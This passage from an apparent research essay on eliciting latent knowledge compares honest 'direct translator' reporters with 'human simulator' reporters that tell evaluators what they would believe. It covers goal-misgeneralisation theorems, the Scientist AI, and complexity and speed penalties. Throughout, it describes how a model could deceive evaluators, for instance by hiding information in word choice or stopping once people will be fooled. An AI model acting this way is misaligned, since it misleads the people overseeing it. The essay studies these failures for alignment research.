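They do suggest several ways to reduce the errors. One is to generate an alternative to each answer and penalize the answer only if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative. In the drug example, reviewers would judge only after something like the mass spectrometer had settled the matter. This scoring also allows more variation in wording. The discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a correct answer can be written in many ways, and that predicting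 which one a person would choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. A reporter that has to reproduce scientists' written theories word for word would therefore benefit more from modelling the scientists than one that only has to say "yes" or "no".

Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be wrong, so that people abstain when in doubt. Christiano and colleagues think that, with this help, people could reach an error rate of about one in a billion on the judgments they do make. That may be realistic for judgments about a diamond on a pedestal, but it seems far too optimistic for theories. Astronomers once trusted Newton's mechanics enough to look for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Another suggestion is to recheck or discard the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. Experiments are needed to measure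 how much fallible raters distort real models.

Most of these remedies work by leaving out cases that people find hard to judge, which are the cases where the two reporters are most likely to give different answers.

### When the feedback is perfect

A system can remain capable in new circumstances while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues gives conditions under which this can happen. Suppose the intended goal and another goal call for exactly the same behaviour in all the training circumstances, but in some other circumstance, the best behaviour for the other goal is very bad for the intended one. If the training strategy might output any system that does as well as possible in training, it might output one that pursues the other goal.

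The proof uses a system that always does what is best for the second goal. Throughout training, its actions are also best for the first goal, so training could produce this system. Outside training, it performs very badly on the first goal.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. In the example that accompanies it, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict whether code is correct. Write *Y* for whether the code really is correct, *E* for the engineer's verdict and *D* for the system's answer. The labels are compatible with two goals:

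Honest goal: reward 1 if *D* is the most probable value of *Y* given what the system can see, and 0 otherwise.

Simulator goal: reward 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

In training, the engineer's verdict is always the most probable value of *Y*, so both goals reward the same answer to every question. The two goals differ on code with a bug so subtle that the engineer would pass it. If the system can tell that the code is probably broken, the honest goal rewards "incorrect" and the simulator goal rewards "correct". Both conditions of Lemma 1 hold, so training may produce a system that predicts the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call this system an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

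More labels of the same kind would not help, because the two goals would still agree on every one of them. Labels from a better engineer who caught the subtle bugs would help, since a simulator of the first engineer would get some of them wrong, but a simulator of the better engineer would still make no errors. The theorem therefore applies again as long as there are bugs the better engineer would miss. The vault's operator and the assisted scientists are also improved evaluators, and the theorem covers any further improvement that still leaves cases where the evaluator would be wrong.

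The proof is short, and its conclusion follows mostly from its assumption. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as *indifferent* between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. They assume that a strategy is indifferent between all robustly capable systems, so they only have to show that the evaluation simulator is one of them. Indifference means only that either output is possible, so the theorem doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

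### From single answers to theories

Friedl and colleagues prove their results only for questions about the values of shared variables. Theories also contain causal claims and new concepts, so extending Theorem 5.2 to them requires some further argument.

Causal claims are the easier part. A variable *M* can represent the mechanism behind a compound's readings, with arrows from *M* to the readings and two possible values, "lowers the marker" and "disturbs the assay". "What causes the drop?" is then a question about the value of *M*. The proof of Theorem 5.2 works for any kind of fact *Y*, as long as *Y* has a most probable value that the evaluator gets right in training and wrong somewhere else. Bengio and colleagues treat hypotheses similarly in the Scientist AI, where every statement names a variable that is either true or false.

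This works well when the mechanism varies from case to case, as it does between compounds, because training can then include many examples whose mechanism is known. It suits the laws of gravity less well, because they are the same everywhere. Developers would have to train on a broader question, such as which theory best explains a given set of data, using older, settled theories. The argument also depends on a list of possible values for *M*, which can't include a theory that nobody has thought of.

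A different argument doesn't depend on the missing concepts. A method that guaranteed honest theories of every kind would have to guarantee them even in the simplest cases, such as one-line theories about variables everyone already shares. Theorem 5.2 rules out that guarantee for any indifferent strategy trained on evaluators' verdicts, so no such strategy can guarantee honest theories of every kind. The argument seems to me decisive about guarantees, but it gives no reason to think that dishonest theories are likely.

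The argument assumes that developers train on theories with the same kind of feedback. But a theory has consequences for many forecasts, so developers could also score how well it agrees with the predictor's forecasts. If that extra score changes which reporter does best in training, the premise of Theorem 5.2 no longer holds. Theories may therefore allow solutions that one-word answers don't.

When the system's concepts don't match human ones at all, it is unclear even what honesty means. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model of the world, and they leave the question open.

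### Whether the theorems cover the Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues are right that the Scientist AI's lack of goals doesn't by itself exempt it from their results. In their mathematics, an agent is only a rule that assigns a way of answering to each set of circumstances, and a system can follow such a rule without wanting anything.

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 assume that the reward follows an evaluator's verdict. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training objective that depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, so an evaluator's approval does not raise an answer's score. Neither theorem applies directly to a system trained this way, though both could if a company later fine-tuned it on human ratings.

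Lemma 1 doesn't mention an evaluator, so it could still apply. One candidate Predictor might give a hidden cause its honest probability, while another gives it the probability that people would assert it. If both did equally well in training, either might be learned. A training objective that measured the distance from the true posterior for every statement would break the tie, because only the posterior would score perfectly. It is much harder to know whether a practical objective does this for causes that nobody observes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty when they write that the wording of a hypothesis isn't enough to fix its meaning, which has to be anchored in the wider pattern of evidence.

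### What the indifference condition leaves open

Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but their theorem covers only indifferent strategies. Gradient descent may not be indifferent even when the loss depends only on behaviour, because the network's architecture and starting weights make some solutions easier to reach than others. Ordinary training might therefore reliably produce direct translators without contradicting the theorem, but the developers would need evidence for this other than the labels.

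They could also break the tie deliberately by rewarding a property that differs between the two reporters even when their answers are the same. In its call for proposals, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone would not be enough and that the loss would have to depend on the structure of the model. The one likely exception it saw was a loss so hard to game that answering honestly would be easier.

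The contest received 197 proposals in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups about 90 per cent of them into families and gives counterexamples to each. One family would reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. If two compounds both give a reading of 60, but one works and the other disturbs the assay, a human simulator writes the same theory for both, while a direct translator writes different ones. But a reporter could also use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among theories that reviewers would find plausible, so its theories would vary from compound to compound without describing what the compounds do.

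Another proposal would penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt fits between two frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But a small change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" can reverse what one means, and an honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly too.

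A third idea was to reward reporters whose answers help another AI, for example by letting it reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, and a long theory has far more room for this than a "yes" or "no". Developers could reword the theory to remove that information, but the reporter might still hide information in claims the reviewers have no firm view on.

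This last counterexample works only if the reporter can hide the information efficiently, which may not always be possible. The Alignment Research Center treated that as a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat. In total it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, none for a complete solution.

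## Penalizing complexity

A direct translator and a human simulator can match every label and still be very different programs. One way to use that difference is to charge the reporter for its size. During training, the developer minimizes

total loss = loss on the labels + λ × size of the reporter

where λ sets how heavily size counts. If both reporters match every label, the smaller one has the lower total for any λ above zero.

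The ideal measure of size is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that does the reporter's job. No procedure can compute this for every program, so developers need substitutes. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode adds up the squares of the reporter's weights. They also mention weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step, and stopping training early. They expect one counterexample to defeat essentially all of these methods, so they don't choose among them.

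### Why the translator might be smaller

A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, with its concepts, the relations among them, and a method of inference, plus a way to extract the observations from the predictor. A direct translator needs only a rule connecting each human concept to the predictor's variables. In the drug example, the simulator would have to encode what reviewers know about drugs, blood and instruments, and how they weigh evidence. The translator would only have to encode which of the predictor's variables stand for the blood marker and for light absorption.

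The gap in complexity should widen if developers train a separate reporter for each narrow question. The translator then needs only one rule, while the simulator still needs nearly all of its human model, because a reviewer's answer to "does this compound disturb the assay?" depends on many of the reviewer's other beliefs. Christiano and colleagues admit that a reporter for a single question may seem useless when people have many questions, but they think one trustworthy answer would be of some use. Developers could, for instance, train a general reporter that has to agree with the narrow ones.

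A theory would then need several narrow reporters, perhaps one for whether a cause is present and another for how strongly it acts. This could work for "assay disturbance", which chemists already understand, but it would help little with a new concept, because nobody could write the question.

### When the translator becomes larger

The simulator's size depends only on how complicated the human model is, while the translator grows as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this growth. They imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics. The rule for recognizing a person gets longer with every layer of physics between the predictor's variables and everyday objects.

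The numbers below are invented. The simulator takes 2 million bits to describe, regardless of the predictor. The translator takes 10,000 bits when the predictor's concepts lie one layer below ours, and ten times as many for each further layer.

| Predictor's concepts | Layers below ours | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | Translator |
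| Molecules | 2 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | Translator |
| Atoms | 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Translator |
| Fields | 4 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Simulator |

At the fourth layer the penalty favors the simulator, and raising λ only increases the simulator's advantage. Asking narrower questions delays this problem until a later layer. If asking a single question cut the translator's complexity to a tenth, the translator would need 1 million bits at the fourth layer, and the penalty would favor it. At the fifth layer it would need 10 million bits, and the penalty would favor the simulator again.

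Christiano and colleagues also give a more precise version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, where simple rules about neighbouring cells determine each cell's next state. The predictor models individual cells. The imaginary people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain what they see with objects such as "D", which has five live cells and moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator stores only how the objects behave. Christiano and colleagues argue that its size grows more slowly, so it is smaller than the translator if the objects are large enough.

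A translator could be shorter if it didn't have to store a complete rule for recognizing each pattern. If a predictor represents everything as quarks, for example, the translator could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and then search for a configuration of quarks that fits those facts. Christiano and colleagues like this idea, but a rule that tracks what people would call a diamond may fit the same facts, so the search needs a restriction that excludes the human simulator. They don't know whether a simple restriction exists.

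The physical example isn't realistic, as its authors say, and its layers can't go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They also suggest that the messiness of a real network might delay the failure. As a caricature, a method that works for a tidy predictor with up to a billion parameters might work for a messy one with up to a trillion, because most of the messy one's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model. The counterexample therefore means the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but it could still be useful for predictors whose concepts are close to ours.

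A complexity penalty is also less effective when the simulator can reuse an existing model of people. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains such a model, and a reporter trained alongside it can use it. If this reduced the complexity counted against the simulator to 50,000 bits, the penalty would favour the translator only at the first layer. A predictor trained only on assay readings contains no model of reviewers, but a laboratory would probably build its reporter from a language model, which has already learned how scientists argue. If the penalty covers only what further training adds, it leaves out most of the simulator's human model.

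### Short reporters, short theories and priors

When the output is a theory, "prefer simplicity" can mean three things: preferring a short program for the reporter, preferring a short text for the theory, or using a prior that favours short theories. These preferences can easily conflict. For example, a short reporter could print a very long list of the predictor's variables, while a reporter containing an entire model of human science could write "the drug works".

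Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "the drug works" takes 40 bits to write and "assay disturbance" takes 60, because it must also specify how the compound interferes with the light. Both explain why the optical reading fell from 100 to 60. A penalty on text length alone selects "the drug works", which is false. More experiments won't change this, because text length doesn't depend on their results.

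A prior uses the same lengths but lets the data outweigh them. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an early proposal for the Scientist AI, suggests a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the theory's length in bits. The posterior is then

P(T | data) ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The 20 extra bits make "assay disturbance" about a million times less probable at the start. Now suppose the laboratory tests similar compounds, and each result is four times as likely if the disturbance theory is right. Each result is then worth 2 bits of evidence, which is enough to pay for 2 bits of extra length.

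| New results | Odds, "assay disturbance" to "the drug works" | Probability of "assay disturbance" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 15 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 |

(The last column assumes that these are the only two theories.) If the predictor assigns these probabilities, an honest reporter writes "the drug works" after five results and "assay disturbance" after fifteen. The prior therefore helps determine which theory an honest reporter writes, but it doesn't make the reporter honest, so developers still need some way to select the direct translator.

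### How more data changes the choice

The arithmetic in the assay example is an instance of a general rule, the *minimum description length* principle. It says to choose whatever gives the shortest total message when somebody has to send both the model and the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the quantity to minimize as

length of the model + N × excess bits per observation

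where N is the number of observations and the excess is what the model's imperfect predictions cost. In the assay example, the disturbance theory costs 60 bits with no excess, and "the drug works" costs 40 + 2N, so they draw level at N = 10.

Marty and colleagues tested whether this rule predicts which features neural networks use. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit determined the answer, but each image also had a colour, which was easy to learn but matched the right answer only in some settings, and a small watermark, drawn from a set of random patterns specific to its setting. The watermarks were informative, but a network had to memorize them. As the amount of data grew, the features the networks used changed as the compression rule predicted.

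More data therefore helps at first, by making it worthwhile to give up the simple shortcut. With still more data, it can become worthwhile to learn a complicated model that exploits quirks of the training settings. This model predicts the training data best but may fail elsewhere. The network learns the feature that works everywhere at dataset sizes between these two points.

Human simulators could benefit from the upper end of that range. In the third row of the layers table, the translator takes up 1 million bits and the simulator 2 million. If 1 per cent of the labels contain patterned mistakes that only the simulator can predict, allowing for them adds about 0.08 bits per label to the translator's loss. If developers weight a bit of size and a bit of label loss equally, the simulator's lower loss makes up for its extra million bits after about 12 million labels. Expert reviewers will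 never label that many theories, so this matters little for a small, careful training set. It could matter if an automated grader supplies the labels and makes the same mistakes every time.

The evidence from the digits is only indirect, because those networks chose among features of an image and didn't have to report another network's knowledge. But it suggests that more data can override a preference for simplicity, even when the penalty stays the same.

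### The language of the theory

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) gives a formula for the length of an equation. An equation with k symbols, n of them distinct, takes k log₂ n bits, plus the bits needed to encode any numbers in it. In a language with a symbol for the tangent, "tan x" has two symbols, both distinct, and takes 2 bits. Without that symbol, one has to write "sin x ÷ cos x", which has five symbols, four of them distinct, and takes 10 bits. The two expressions mean the same thing, but a prior of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits, makes the shorter one 256 times as probable.

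Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open. The choice matters a great deal for the human-simulator problem, because a language built from human concepts makes human theories short. Bengio presents this as an advantage. A theory already in an encyclopedia can be specified in very few bits by its entry number, while a new theory has to be spelled out, though this takes fewer bits if it builds on existing concepts. In an encyclopedia of a million entries, an entry number takes about 20 bits. If a new theory takes 200 bits, the evidence has to favor it by 180 bits to make up the difference, which would take 90 results at 2 bits each.

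This caution is sensible, and enough evidence will overcome it, but it makes the two reporters harder to tell apart. Reviewers tend to accept familiar theories, and a predictor with this prior will often rate them as more probable too. The reporters will then give different answers mainly about new theories with a good deal of evidence behind them, the kind that would make the system valuable.

An honest report may also depart from accepted science because a different equation describes the predictor's data more economically. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) searched 5.2 million equations for those that best describe how fast the universe has expanded, using galaxies that serve as clocks and a catalogue of exploding stars. About 40 described the data more economically than the standard Friedmann equation. Cosmologists have good reason to keep the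 Friedmann equation, because it follows from general relativity, which explains much else. But a predictor trained only on these data might use one of the 40, and an honest report would then give that equation, while a human simulator would give the Friedmann equation.

A prior also can't favor a short theory that the system never considers. Desmond describes a test in which six programs tried to recover the equation of the bell curve from 100,000 data points. Exhaustive search found the equation in its simplest form. Of the other five programs, four found only approximations and one found an unnecessarily long form of the equation. Exhaustive search isn't a general solution, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the equation. A typical run takes about 200 hours of processor time to cover equations with up to ten symbols.

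Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for the Scientist AI. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories, so that it at least considers those. This helps when the best theory is already known but doesn't make new ones easier to find.

They also argue that the prior will work against theories with hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would reduce a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and would probably make its predictions worse too. The argument is plausible for material added to a theory that is already complete. It is weaker for a theory selected because people will accept it, such as "the drug works", which contains no extra instructions and may be shorter than the alternative.

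### Are compact theories easy to understand?

In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the system's theories will tend to be interpretable because its prior favours compact ones. Human scientists also look for concise mechanisms, often expressed in mathematics or ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to break a large theory into many small mechanisms, each with only a few variables. In principle, the system could output the weights of a specialized neural network as its "theory", but this would take so many bits that it would be a last resort.

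Small mechanisms are easier to inspect than one large network, and an explicit list of causes lets a chemist see that "light absorption" is missing. This argument is strongest where a compact explanation exists and uses concepts people already have.

But a short theory can still be hard to understand. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, although working out the best move exactly is beyond any computer. A person can learn all the rules in an afternoon and still have no idea why a strong program prefers a particular move. Scientists with a short theory could be in the same position if they can't work out what it implies about their experiment. (The design also puts theories with costly inference at a disadvantage, but that is a matter of computation, not length.)

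Compression can also make the text harder to read. If a complicated combination of variables appears in thousands of mechanisms, the shortest description gives it a symbol and defines it once. The symbol may not match any human concept, and its definition may run to several pages. The theory would be shorter than one written in familiar terms, but few people could follow it.

Bengio had earlier suggested a separate regularizer for readability, which would reward theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. Failing that, the concepts in a theory should at least be interpretable, even if the relations between them are too complicated to put into words. Such a regularizer would be unnecessary if short theories were always readable.

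Some subjects may have no compact theory. Bengio and colleagues claim that their approach can still match the predictive power of a single large network while being much easier to interpret. Their evidence is indirect. By their own account, researchers have so far used the relevant methods only on specialized theories that a fairly small network can write. The claim still needs a test on a subject where large opaque networks currently predict best. It would be strong evidence if people could read the system's theories on that subject and use them to predict about as well as the large networks do.

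An interpretable theory can still be dishonest. Reviewers may accept "The drug works", for example, partly because it is so clear.

### When simplicity recovers the real variables

A preference for simple functions might also help by making the predictor represent the real causes of its data, which would make the translator's job easier. Data alone can't ensure that it does, because many sets of latent variables generally fit the same observations equally well. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that a bias towards simplicity can ensure it under certain conditions.

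In their setup, every latent variable is either +1 or −1, and the observations are a function of these variables. The network learns many tasks at once. It first turns the observations into an internal representation, then uses that to compute each task's answer. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, and its *degree* is the number of variables in the largest product. The authors measure the whole network's complexity as the sum of the degrees of its parts, and assume that training finds the network with the lowest total.

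In the drug example, suppose *a* records whether a compound lowers the marker and *b* records whether it absorbs light, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. A network could store *a* and *b*, or it could store *a* and the product *ab*, which records whether the two answers match. Both networks hold the same information, because multiplying *a* by *ab* gives *b*. But "does it absorb light?" has degree 1 for the first network and degree 2 for the second, and the degrees are reversed for "do the answers match?"

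If the network's tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible tasks, these advantages cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that all representations that keep all the information are then equally simple on average. But if the sample even slightly favors tasks that are simple in terms of the real variables, the simplest network recovers every real variable as the number of tasks goes to infinity, except that it may reorder them and swap +1 and −1.

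Whether a complexity penalty favors recovering the latent variables also depends on the number of tasks. For a single task, a network that goes straight from observations to answer is never more complex than one that recovers the latent variables first. With several tasks, recovering them first gives a simpler network once the total reduction in degree across tasks exceeds the square of the number of latent variables. For 20 latent variables that threshold is 400, so if each task became simpler by 2 degrees, it would take more than 200 tasks to exceed it. A predictor trained on many instruments and compounds is therefore more likely to find the real causes than one trained on a single assay.

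Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how well it applies to the human-simulator problem. The first is that the observations determine every latent variable. In the drug example, a reading of 60 could come from a drug that works or from a compound that absorbs light, so the optical assay alone violates the assumption. The theorem covers the case only if other observations, such as those from a mass spectrometer, distinguish the two explanations. The second assumption is that the answer to some tasks, however few, is itself a latent variable. The authors think they can often drop this assumption, but haven't proved it. No such task would exist for a cause that nobody can observe.

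The network's design also has to suit the tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that with an unsuitable design, even the simplest network can learn a scrambled version of the real variables. They illustrate the importance of design with networks that learn polynomials, such as curves containing *x*² or *x*³. Standard networks fitted the curves within the training range but went wrong outside it. Replacing half of their basic building blocks with linear or squaring ones greatly improved the results. A similar change helped a network predict how objects move and collide at speeds and sizes it hadn't seen in training. Zhang and colleagues describe these small experiments as proofs of concept.

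LeJEPA is a training method that gives related observations similar internal representations while keeping the overall distribution of those representations Gaussian (bell-shaped). In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that LeJEPA recovers the latent variables up to a linear transformation, because the training objective penalizes every degree of nonlinearity. The guarantee covers worlds whose latent variables change over time under fixed rules with added noise, and among these it holds only if the variables are Gaussian. When these conditions hold approximately, LeJEPA still approximately recovers the variables.

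A linear transformation can still mix the variables, so that one number inside the network combines a drug's effect with light absorption. *DSReg* (2026) adds a penalty that favours sparse dependencies, and proves that this separates the individual variables if no two of them leave identical traces in the observations. A drug's effect and light absorption don't meet this condition when the optical assay is the only instrument, since either can lower the reading to 60.

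If a predictor did recover 1,000 real variables up to order and sign, a translator would need only about 9,500 bits to record their order and signs, far fewer than the 2 million bits the simulator needed in the layers example. But the variables that generate the data needn't be the ones people use. In the Game of Life the real variables are the cells, so a predictor that recovered them perfectly would still need a translator that stores every large pattern. A predictor of human biology that recovered the positions of atoms would have the same problem. These theorems also cover only the predictor's representation, so training could still attach a human simulator to a predictor that had found every real variable.

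## Penalizing computation time and reliance on late results

A human simulator may be the smaller program, but it has more work to do each time it answers. It has to reason from the observations back to their causes as a person would, even if the question is simple. The predictor has already done reasoning of this kind to make its forecast, so a direct translator can look up the result. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider charging the reporter for time instead of size:

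total loss = loss on the labels + λ × time taken to answer

The pseudocode for this penalty starts a clock, runs the reporter on a question and reads the clock when the reporter finishes. In practice, developers would calculate the time from the network's design and the input, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The penalty has no effect unless the weights control how long the reporter runs. An ordinary network performs the same operations on every input, so developers would have to give it a way to stop early.

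### Looking up an answer or working it out

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound disturbs its assay, and the translator needs a billion operations to find and translate the relevant variables. The simulator checks every combination of 30 yes-or-no hypotheses about the sample, such as whether a certain contaminant is present. There are 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, and each takes 1,000 operations to check, so the simulator needs about a trillion operations, roughly a thousand times as many as the translator. If both match every label, any λ above zero favours the translator.

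The lookup gets slower as the predictor grows. In a net with 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may require reading a great many nodes, which takes a lot of computation even if each node takes little. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to compare every cell in a pattern. If the simulator's running time stayed the same, the simulator would eventually be faster than the translator, just as it eventually becomes smaller than the translator under a complexity penalty.

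But the simulator's running time can change. Many real inference problems are too hard to solve exactly, so the simulator approximates, and its answers improve if it runs for longer. The translator benefits from all the inference the predictor has done. A larger predictor has usually done more inference, so the translator's advantage may grow with the predictor's size.

### Making the training cases hard enough

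This advantage disappears if the training cases are easy. Suppose a quick simulator checks only the 100 most likely explanations, which takes 100,000 operations. It is 10,000 times faster than the translator, and if those 100 always include the right explanation, it also matches every label.

The table compares the reporters on two training sets. Label loss is the share of wrong answers, and the time penalty adds 0.01 for every billion operations. In the second set, the quick simulator gets the hard cases wrong.

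| Reporter | Operations per answer | Total loss, all cases easy | Total loss, 5 per cent of cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Simulator that checks every combination | 1.07 trillion | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Simulator that checks 100 explanations | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

The quick simulator has the lower total on the easy set, and the translator has the lower total on the mixed one. A stronger penalty would reverse the second result. If λ were ten times as large, the translator's total would rise to 0.1, and training would select the quick simulator, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

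A useful training case has an answer that people know for certain and that the predictor works out anyway to make its forecasts, but that takes a lot of work to infer from the observations using human concepts. Difficulty alone isn't enough. For example, the predictor probably couldn't decode an encrypted message either, so the translator would have no answer to look up.

A chemist could try to make such cases by choosing which of 30 contaminants to add to a sample and recording the choice as the label. Labelling takes no inference, but somebody with only the readings might have to consider a billion combinations. If the contaminants also affect later measurements, working out which ones are present would help the predictor. Their effects would have to interact, because if each contaminant left its own separate trace, the simulator could simply check for each of the 30 separately.

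Christiano and colleagues were much more hopeful here than with the earlier counterexamples, because they couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. One reason may be that a few more hypotheses make the simulator much slower. Twenty interacting hypotheses produce about a million combinations, and a simulator that has to check them all takes as long as the translator. If a bigger predictor makes the translator's lookup 1,000 times slower, ten more hypotheses slow the simulator by about as much. Developers can't raise the simulator's complexity in the same way, since there is probably a limit to how complicated a model people can build by doing science. Developers may also need relatively few of these cases, so they can devote a lot of resources to each one.

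Nobody has a general method for producing them. Christiano and colleagues would ask highly skilled people to devise them case by case. Some entrants in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge suggested hiding random parts of the input, so that a simulator would have to work out what the judges had seen. The Alignment Research Center replied that a modified simulator could give the best answer available under that uncertainty. Incomplete input makes reasoning harder, but it does so equally for any predictor that works with the same input.

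A reporter could achieve a lower total loss than any in the table by running the quick simulation when a case looks easy and the translator when it looks hard. If it can always tell the two apart on the mixed set, it averages about 50 million operations and its total loss is only 0.0005. But it would fail on a disturbance that looks exactly like a working drug. Preventing this requires training on hard cases that look easy, and chemists can add only those they already know how to make.

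Even so, a reporter of this kind would be progress, because it would contain a translator somewhere inside it. Christiano and colleagues think that finding any task for which direct translation is useful might solve the hardest part of the problem. People would then play the penalized question-answering game with AI assistance, while training finds information that helps them play well. That information might include a translator and various shortcuts. For real questions, they would use the translator and ignore the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50 per cent chance of improving the penalties enough for this.

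### Why speed needs a size penalty too

*Speed priors* are preferences for programs that run quickly. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay in reply to this proposal, questions whether they can select the direct translator. A strong enough preference for speed produces a lookup table of memorized training answers. It could list "assay disturbance" for one compound and "the drug works" for another, but it would be useless for a new one.

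To prevent memorization, developers have to penalize size as well, so the translator must save enough time to make up for its extra length, however great. The essay reports many attempts to supplement a simplicity penalty with terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none of these terms worked without the simplicity penalty.

Developers could avoid the balancing problem by counting the logic gates in a circuit that does the reporter's job. Every gate adds to both the circuit's size and its total work, so developers don't have to tune separate weights for the two. The essay leaves open whether this balances them correctly.

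A preference for speed can also damage a program that seems to have learned the right thing. The essay describes spheres bouncing in a box, where each sphere hits only its close neighbours during training. A fast program checks for collisions only between those neighbours, so it fails once the spheres start to mix. A reporter trained under a time penalty could fail in the same way. If all the planted compounds disturb the assay by absorbing light, the fastest translator checks only for absorption and misses a compound that glows.

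These are good reasons not to expect a guarantee. They matter less to a laboratory that can keep some labelled compounds out of training, because testing on those compounds would immediately reveal a lookup table. According to the essay, a shift towards speed would probably make systems safer overall, though possibly less capable.

Several prize-winning proposals involve training a sequence of reporters to keep the translator's penalty low. Developers start with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, then improve the predictor in small steps and penalize only the changes to the reporter. Updating a translator should then incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor can acquire an entirely new way of predicting. For example, it might start with rules of thumb about families of compounds, then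 add a simulation of their atoms and average the two forecasts. Even if the new method has little weight at first, the translator needs a new set of rules for it, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier.

### Reading the predictor before it finishes

A predictor works out some facts before others. In the vault, it must work out what the robber does before what the camera will show, so the predicted footage comes last. Results that depend on earlier ones are *downstream* of them. An honest answer about the diamond shouldn't need the footage, so a reporter that relies on it is suspect.

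Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's results to read, then penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. They compare this to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a neural network and preferring the earliest one that works. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all the predictor's reasoning itself.

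The pseudocode uses a single measure of computation time for both penalties. The predictor settles uncertain facts one at a time, using a random number for each. The reporter gets the early footage, the planned actions and the random numbers, but not the facts the predictor settled. It can recalculate any of them, but to reach a late one it must first calculate the earlier ones it depends on.

Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to reach the final footage, each step takes 10 million operations, and the theft happens at step 20. The translator needs 200 million operations to reach the theft, plus more to translate it. The simulator needs a billion operations to reach the footage, plus more to reason about it as a person would.

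The difference is clearest when evidence turns up late. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who puts a false screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Long afterwards, the screen rips and people realize what happened. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because the judges' answer depends on it.

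### When the verdict comes before the truth

If every further step is heavily penalized, the reporter does best to read the predictor's results in order and stop once reading more is unlikely to improve its answer enough to justify the penalty. An honest reporter stops when it has good reason to believe that the diamond is safe, while a faster one stops when it has good reason to believe either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. The two give the same answers on training cases where people judge correctly, so the penalty favours the faster one if its extra stopping condition ever saves time.

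Christiano and colleagues use the example of a very competent robber to show how this goes wrong. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it permanently shows a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera has been compromised, people are certain to see nothing wrong, but whether the robber will take the diamond is not yet settled. The faster reporter stops at this point and answers that the diamond is safe. The vault's own plan could include the same kind of tampering.

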